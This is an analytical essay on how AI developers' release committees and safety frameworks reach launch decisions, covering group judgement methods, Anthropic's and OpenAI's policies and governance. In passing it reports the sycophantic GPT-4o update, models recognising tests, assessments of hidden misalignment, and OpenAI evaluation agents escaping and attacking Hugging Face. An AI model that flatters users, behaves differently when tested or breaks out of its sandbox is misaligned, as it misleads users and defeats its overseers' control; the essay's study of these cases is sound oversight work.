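In 2002, Wade Robison and three colleagues, including the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, argued in the engineers' defence that they did not have all of those temperatures that evening. The engineers had relied on physical evidence, mainly that hot gas had blown much more soot past the seals on the coldest flight than on the warm one, and they had reached the right answer. This defence is fair, and it places the fault in how the group worked. The people demanding proof did not ask for data from the missing flights, and four senior managers made Thiokol's final decision without a vote by the engineers. NASA's top launch officials never heard that the engineers had objected.

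A developer can repeat the statistical mistake by reading only the transcripts in which a model misbehaved. For example, a model might write that it suspected a test in 900 of its 1,000 runs, and misbehave in 10 of those and 10 of the other 100. It then misbehaved in about 1% of the runs where it suspected a test and 10% of the rest, which is alarming. In the 20 transcripts with misbehavior, though, suspicion would seem to make no difference, because it appears in exactly half of them. The committee also needs the 980 uneventful runs, at least as a count, to compare the two rates.

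### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests of the update generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' concerns, mainly because the users in the trial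 had liked it.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The committee had a full set of results but gave the user trial too much weight. The trial measured whether users liked the model, which was good evidence on many questions but close to worthless for detecting sycophancy. People often enjoy agreement, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the trial counted the same kind of rating, so to some extent it only confirmed that the training had worked.

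This case also involved a hidden profile. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and company researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process did not yet include that research.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers. This is clear in hindsight, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If one update in 20 is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, then an update that makes them uneasy has about a 17% chance of being bad. That is too low to justify abandoning the update but far too high to ignore. The sensible response would have been to hold the update for a few days and ask the testers what bothered them.

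OpenAI changed its launch review to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It promised to block on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The promise about qualitative signals is the most important change, because the next unexpected problem will probably be something other than sycophancy. It is also the easiest to break, because OpenAI did not define how strong a signal has to be.

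### Rating before talking

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to write down their ratings before they hear anyone else's. This keeps reviewers from influencing each other, so it is a different safeguard from having one judge rate each measure separately. If five reviewers each estimate a risk with a typical error of 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 4.5 points. If their influence on each other gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 7.7 points.

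The EMA's template includes a small version of this. Two lead reviewers independently write their views on how important each effect is and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. By day 120 of the procedure, they merge these into one position. Averaging only two views gains little, but each reviewer has to form a view before reading a consensus, and any disagreement is recorded before anyone can play it down.

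It also matters when the group shares its ratings. In experiments published in 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the other members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards and made worse decisions. Many groups begin meetings by asking where everyone stands, which is probably the worst way to start. A chair can instead collect the votes on release in advance, keep them sealed, and first ask each specialist to report the findings that nobody else has seen.

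Another option is to appoint someone to argue against the favoured choice. In the experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the decisive facts are harder to uncover. A developer would need the benefit most in those cases.

### Delphi and IDEA

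Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Experts answer privately, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and often the reasons. The experts then revise their answers. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the average or median. Because the answers are anonymous, the experts don't know which one came from the head of research, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

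Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi was more accurate than averaging people's first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it beat other structured methods, so using a structured method seems to matter more than which one a group chooses. Many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, whose answers the researchers could look up.

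Experts in a Delphi process never talk to each other, so they can misunderstand the question in different ways. Australian researchers developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which keeps the private estimates but adds discussion. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ, to clear up ambiguities and share evidence. Nobody has to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

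Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 by asking 76 participants in eight groups to forecast 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and the discussion round improved both. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only events that people could soon check, unlike a catastrophe.

Release committees can still use IDEA for questions that have a definite answer, such as how many hours outside testers will need to break a safeguard. It works poorly for "Is the model safe?", because averaging the answers is meaningless when reviewers mean different things by "safe". The protocol is also in slight tension with the finding that people are less attentive when they know others' preferences. Anonymous numerical estimates are probably less distracting than declared votes for or against a release, but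 nobody seems to have tested this with release committees.

A committee can complete two rounds on a handful of questions in a few days, so time shouldn't be a serious obstacle even when a release is only weeks away.

### Written reasons

European regulators approved the cancer drug docetaxel in 1995 with only a brief justification. The committee agreed that there was "sufficient clinical data to support clinical safety and efficacy", according to Kouroumalis (2017) in *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*. Readers could not tell from this which side effects worried the members or what had outweighed them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now asks reviewers to rank the effects by importance, justify the ranking, and explain the trade-off. In the United States, the summary of each drug review must also explain how reviewers' differences of opinion were resolved, according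 to Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Framework To Come Online In FY 2014*.

The evidence that writing down reasons improves a decision is weaker than the evidence for Delphi. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research found that having to justify a judgement makes people think more carefully mainly when they know about it beforehand and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it. A release committee that writes its reasons after the announcement, for executives who wanted the launch, meets neither condition.

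Members should know before they see the results that they will have to explain their decision, ideally to outside readers as well as their own management. The most useful parts of the explanation are those a committee would be tempted to leave out. For the GPT-4o update, the group would have had to write that some testers felt uneasy, that no test covered what might be bothering them, and that it went ahead because users in a small trial had liked the update. Writing down that last reason might have led someone to ask whether users' approval could rule out the problem.

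## Should the decision rule be fixed before the results are known?

A release committee can go further than promising to explain its decision by settling, before any results arrive, which results would lead to which decision. This is separate from the choice between a formula and judgement. If the developer of versions A and B sees the scores before it picks the weights, it can get either answer from a formula by changing how much weight monitoring gets. A committee that relies on judgement can still commit in advance to the question it will answer and the number of votes a release needs.

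| | Formula | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before the results | Hold back any model that scores below 60 for monitoring | Five named reviewers vote on a question written in advance, and four must approve |
| Settled after the results | Staff choose the weights once they have seen the scores | Executives discuss whatever seems relevant |

### Why commit early

By the time the test results come in, a company has usually paid for the training, told customers to expect a new model and watched a rival release one. Even honest people under that pressure can nearly always find a respectable reason to read a result favourably. Suppose there are five defensible ways to combine the results, and each would wrongly pass a dangerous model 10% of the time. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing if the developer picks one method beforehand, but a 41% chance if the developer tries all five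 and uses whichever one passes the model, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.9⁵).

Medical researchers have long worried about the same problem. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. By the time the other 25 were published, researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of those trials found a significant benefit. Ordinary care also improved over those decades, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

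A fixed rule also lets outsiders check what the company did against the rule and the result. Mowshowitz was objecting to the lack of such a commitment when he complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have changed its answer on biological weapons.

Setting a target well in advance also lets staff know what to build. Holden Karnofsky, who led development of the 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, criticized the earlier versions but credited them with a partial success. Making models hard to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons took work from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky doubts that this would have happened without a published commitment, but he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

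### Why wait

Whoever writes a rule in advance has to guess which tests will still be informative when the model is ready. OpenAI already thinks that two of the four biology tests it used to decide whether Astra was "High" may be too easy. Such a rule also leaves out evidence that nobody planned for. When expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, a rule limited to the planned tests would have given their concern no weight.

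A rule can also bias the findings it depends on. Suppose a company must stop work for a year if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, but can carry on as normal if it finds that the model has fallen just short. Everyone who designs, runs or interprets the tests knows which finding the company would prefer. The commercial pressure that the commitment was meant to keep out of the decision then influences the finding instead, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

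### Rules and standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a similar choice for lawmakers in a 1992 article. A legislature can ban driving at more than 55 miles per hour, which is a rule, or ban driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether someone works out what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards in court, as with a standard. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time a court applies it or a driver has to guess what a court will decide. Rules therefore take less work overall for situations that arise often and in much the same form, while standards take less for rare and varied ones.

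Suppose a developer needs 60 person-days to work out a rule and 5 more to apply it to each model, while judging a model from scratch takes 25. The two methods take the same total time after three models, and the rule saves time from the fourth. But if the rule is out of date after two models, it will have taken 70 person-days, compared with 50 for judgement. Developers release only a few frontier models a year and their tests go out of date quickly, so judging each model from scratch may well take less work for the release decision as a whole. A rule clearly takes less work for marking a jailbreak test that staff run thousands of times.

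Kaplow argued that a rule can take account of as many facts as a standard, because its writers can make it as detailed as they like. He objected that the common assumption that standards are more accurate rests on comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. The advantage of a standard is that whoever applies it can use information that nobody had when the law was written. This matters a great deal for AI, because one new model can make last year's tests useless.

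Unlike a driver, who doesn't get to decide what "excessive" means, an AI developer usually interprets its own standards. This strengthens the case for rules, even where a standard would take less work. Courts treat earlier rulings as precedents, which gradually turn a standard into something like a rule. A release committee could do the same by keeping written reasons for its decisions and requiring itself to explain any departure from them.

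### From tests to arguments at Anthropic

Anthropic has gradually moved from rules towards standards. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework. The policy listed the protections required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. It also fixed testing details, such as how often to test and how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities.

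Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of those details in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

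The late tests and the replaced tasks support flexibility, because a better test is worth a short delay. The missing techniques don't support it, because a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability can miss a real danger. Anthropic found the omission by checking its work against what it had written down.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, kept the capability thresholds but dropped the prespecified tests. Staff instead had to make an affirmative case, using the best available evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company explains in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Version 2.0 also required only further investigation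 of a model that could survive and copy itself without human help, whereas the first version had automatically required stronger safeguards.

Anthropic loosened its policy twice more in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May it stopped requiring its security standard for more dangerous models to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the risks in question. That may be right, but Anthropic first applied the standard later the same month. When a company changes a rule just before it has to follow it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so to correct the rule or to make it easier to meet.

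### The Opus 4.6 judgement

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

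Anthropic handled this doubt well. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the sabotage risk of every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of the work that the threshold would have required, whether or not Opus 4.6 had crossed it. But a developer would be much more reluctant to pause as a precaution than to write a report.

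### Dropping the pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version's main argument was that if one company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can do less safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections, but made stronger security against theft by states a recommendation and dropped the implied commitment to pause.

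In its place, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also has to mention any notable departures from the safeguards it described last time. If it believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must also describe those competitors, describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and have the report approved at a higher level.

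Anthropic has therefore committed in advance to how it will judge risk, but not to what level of risk would stop a release. It could report that the risk is high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and still comply fully with its policy. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and it would eventually like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

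Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

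These conditions are very hard to meet. Anthropic would need to know about its rivals' unreleased models for the first and their safeguards for the second, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions hold. The second commitment would also stop applying if even one competitor were careless.

### The argument over version 3.0

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say they were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think that the company had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use an escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little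 risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they preferred.

The escape clause meant that the old commitment was never unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

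Karnofsky defends the change largely by pointing to the problems that arise when reaching a threshold triggers very burdensome requirements. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. People took the policy to require security against state-backed theft by then, which Karnofsky believed was impossible without a pause that might last years. This put staff under pressure to either argue that models were below the thresholds or define the required protections loosely. Karnofsky thinks a company should commit to ambitious but achievable goals, rather than derive its goals from an abstract idea of what would make risk low.

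Karnofsky also argued that there may be no clear threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a good deal of work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that promises to pause at a threshold has to decide what to do while the evidence is unclear, which may be for most of a year.

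Critics replied that Anthropic's employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that a company isn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Some also argued that a developer can't move as fast as careless ones and still be careful.

The critics are right about what Anthropic lost, because it changed the rule as it neared the thresholds that would have made the rule hard to keep, which is when a commitment is supposed to hold. Karnofsky's argument is good evidence that this commitment was badly designed, but not that Anthropic couldn't have kept a different firm commitment. Williams and Freund suggest some less demanding ones, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

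The roadmap gives some support to Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programmes combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, and it said in advance that it would write a report comparing its results with theirs. It declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. The result is useful, although Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself. A goal that a company expects to reach also puts much less pressure on it than a promise to stop.

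### Inside a Risk Report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reaches its verdict on misaligned AI in stages. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm if it were wrong. It also argues that it has considered enough ways things could go wrong. It then assesses specific routes to catastrophe, lists the limitations of the analysis, and assesses the overall risk.

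One of these steps shows how the company combines verbal judgements. Four lines of evidence support the claim that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely":

| Evidence | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way it trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
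| Direct tests of these models | Unlikely |

None of the four lines of evidence supports "very unlikely" alone, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose each would look reassuring half the time even if a model were severely misaligned. All four would then look reassuring one time in 16 if they are independent, but one time in two if they all have the same blind spot. Models' ability to recognise tests could create such a blind spot, because it may have affected both the experience with earlier models and the direct tests. A formula would have needed an explicit assumption about independence, whereas readers of a written argument have to look for it.

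Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. The review may find errors, but a model from the same family can't provide independent reassurance about its own hidden goals.

The report also contained an embarrassing correction. Anthropic had left its biological weapons filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Its review led it to downgrade the verdict it had reached in February. A company that had promised to pause without adequate protections would have had a strong reason to play this down, so the disclosure supports the argument for reports without automatic penalties. But it also shows the danger of relying on such reports, because for months readers of the February report had a verdict that was too favourable and no way to find out.

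### A threshold without a pause

Anthropic has also kept changing the definition of its threshold for AI that automates AI research.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower threshold: a model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Higher threshold: a model can dramatically speed up the scaling of AI |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
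| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automated research |

The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), developers normally get three times as much computing power in a year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of such progress in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

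Much of this rule depends on judgement, although it looks precise. To know whether progress has doubled, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have been without AI's help. It also has to decide whether automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, is a plausible cause. The word "expects" means it has to make a forecast as well. Fixing a number in advance doesn't remove much discretion if people still have to estimate the baseline.

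In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was speeding up its research in line with current trends. On 9 November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met its threshold for research acceleration either, though it called this uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's finding that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research is also compatible with both, because the rate of progress could double well before AI replaces every researcher. Mowshowitz was more critical, and titled a section of his review "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy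 Threat Model 2".

The announcement fits the theory that companies are less willing to declare that they have reached a threshold when doing so triggers burdensome requirements. In February, under the old policy, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was below a much lower threshold. Nine months later, when reaching a threshold required work on security, monitoring and outside review but not a pause, it declared that it had reached a higher one before any single model had reached it. This is only one case, and the models had improved a great deal in between, so we can't tell from it how much the policy change contributed. A company about to sell shares also has other reasons to tell investors that its research is speeding up.

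### Twelve frameworks compared

Other developers also leave themselves a lot of discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasons for every score and combined the scores into a weighted average. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The table also shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

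| Area | Median | Copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict what companies will decide, or to tell afterwards whether they kept their word. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Like Anthropic, most companies had committed to a procedure but not to a limit on risk. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% for setting out how they make release decisions, but all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

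The low scores don't show that discretion leads to worse decisions. Stelling and colleagues chose to score firm language higher than flexible language, so flexible frameworks were bound to score badly. They assessed companies' written frameworks, not their behaviour, and used Anthropic's policy from before version 3.0. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the third-placed framework, from the technology company G42. The finding about predictability is more secure, because anyone can see that "may consider" doesn't rule out any decision.

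The study also gives an example of a rule that changed after the results were known. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. In August it published the final framework, without those thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons, but unlike Anthropic, which explained its own retreat at length, it published no explanation that would let outsiders tell whether it had learned something or just removed an obstacle.

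Laws that enforce companies' own promises could lead companies to word them even more vaguely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promises to hold back any model scoring below 60 can be fined for releasing one that scores 59, but it avoids that risk if it promises only to "consider" the score. Regulators who want firm commitments will probably have to specify some of them directly.

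### Changing a rule after the results

No developer can write a rule that will never need to change, so it also has to decide in advance how it can change the rule. Suppose the developer of versions A and B has promised to hold back any model that scores below 60 for monitoring. Version A scores 43, and staff then notice what looks like a flaw in the test. The flaw may be real, and holding back a safe model because of a broken test would help nobody. But staff should ask whether they would have looked for the flaw if A had scored 83. If the same flaw could also have raised B's score of 79, they should correct both scores.

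A simple safeguard is to let the developer tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only for the next model. With this safeguard, xAI could still have removed its thresholds, but not for a model that had already exceeded them. The developer would sometimes delay a safe model, so it could allow an exception if outside experts with no stake in the launch confirm that the test was broken.

It is also easier to report a result honestly when the consequences are smaller. The developer could run more tests if a model scores below 75, limit it to vetted users below 60, and hold it back entirely only below 45, instead of stopping all work at a score of 60. Version A would still be held back. But if a model scored 61, losing two points would restrict its release instead of cancelling it, so staff would have less reason to argue over them.

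## Who should make the final judgement?

Whatever a developer commits to in advance, someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and take responsibility for the result. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the person who gathered the evidence should have that role.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

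If Rudner is right, an evaluator who reports that a model "can't help a novice make a biological weapon" has already made part of the release decision by judging what chance of being wrong is tolerable. Readers of the report can't see what that chance was.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave other people to decide what to do about it. His example was a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the vaccine than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict could be right for both.

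The same is true of a release decision. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* is the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *D* is the cost of a needless delay, releasing it is better on average when

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one if only vetted users had access, and 999 times as bad if the public did. The limits on *p* are then 1% for vetted users and 0.1% for the public. If evaluators estimate *p* at 0.5%, the developer should offer the model to vetted users but not to the public. If the evaluators had reported only "safe" or "unsafe", their verdict would have been wrong for one of the two decisions.

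Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% seems to have accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, which again requires judging that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a claim about that confidence. This answer works well for one person's beliefs but less well for an evaluation team, whose members may have different degrees of confidence and have to agree on what to report.

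In a 2000 article, Heather Douglas found value judgements even earlier in the process. The article describes research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer tends to overstate the danger, and counting none tends to understate it. Choosing between those errors is a value judgement, which the pathologist makes before anyone calculates a probability.

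Evaluators face the same choice with transcripts. If 1,000 transcripts contain 10 clear violations and 30 doubtful ones, the violation rate is 1% or 4%, depending on whether they count the doubtful ones. They still have to choose, but they can report both figures and explain that the first may be too low and the second too high. OpenAI did something similar when it published GPT-6 Astra's biology scores both with and without refusals counted as successes.

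Jeffrey's division of labour therefore seems right for the final decision, as long as evaluators also report the choices behind their numbers. Evaluators know more than anyone else about what the model did, but that doesn't give them special authority on how much risk the public should bear.

Some decisions are too urgent for a division of labour. The group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, describes the events before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. The responders had only hours and little evidence to judge how bad an error would be. No board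 could have made that judgement for them, but somebody senior could have told them beforehand to stop the test if in doubt.

### Six candidates

At least six people or groups could make the final judgement on a release. They differ in what they know, how much they stand to gain from a launch, who can hold them to account, and how fast they can act.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Answers to | Speed |
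|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | Deepest on its own tests | Limited, since its members are employees | Managers | Days |
| Internal safety committee | Broad, across all the hazards | Limited, since executives appoint it | Chief executive | Days |
| Chief executive | Mostly summaries, plus the business case | Lowest | Board, investors and courts | Hours |
| Board | Summaries | Higher if members have no stake in sales | Owners and courts | Days to weeks |
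| Outside assessor | Deep where the company gives access | High if it can afford to lose the company's work | Mainly its own reputation | Weeks |
| Regulator | Little without the company's help | High | Elected governments and courts | Weeks to months |

The people who know a model best work for the company that wants to sell it. Outsiders can't learn as much from published results, because much of the useful knowledge is in transcripts, abandoned tests and conversations.

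*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, argues that no small team of evaluators can draw out everything a model can do the way internet users will after release. The commentary favours requiring several groups to sign off, and cites the Challenger launch as an example of what can happen otherwise.

An evaluation team's independence also depends on whom it reports to. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If so, the evaluators don't report to someone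 whose main job is to launch products, although the head of safety still works for the chief executive.

### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

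These rules are in an appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the same appendix for details of who decides. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but the April 2025 version was still the latest when Not For Private Gain reviewed it the next month.

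The advisory group has little formal power. The company's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so someone who opposed a launch could soon lose their seat. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The group's influence comes mainly from its records. OpenAI documents its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the group would probably have to explain the decision to staff.

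The Safety and Security Committee is stronger. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they secured commitments that the committee would belong to the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit and could require safeguards or halt a release. Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He added that its requests for more information had often caused delays too, and that nobody had pushed back. We don't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so we can't tell how dangerous a model has to look before the committee asks for a delay.

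Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can oversee the company properly. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. At the time of the group's review, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit also has a financial conflict because it owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion. If a delay cut the company's value by 1%, the nonprofit would have about $2 billion less to give away. Directors are supposed to ignore this, but they almost certainly know about it.

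The committee has since gained some expertise. On 9 September 2026, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board to serve on the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that suits boards too. An expert on a committee is most useful if the committee hears about problems in time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the agents' earlier escapes before the agents reached Hugging Face.

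### Anthropic's arrangements

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, make the final decision together. Under version 3.0 of the policy (2026), which the company has since updated, staff experts draft each Risk Report and a separate group of staff looks for weaknesses in it. The two executives then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release.

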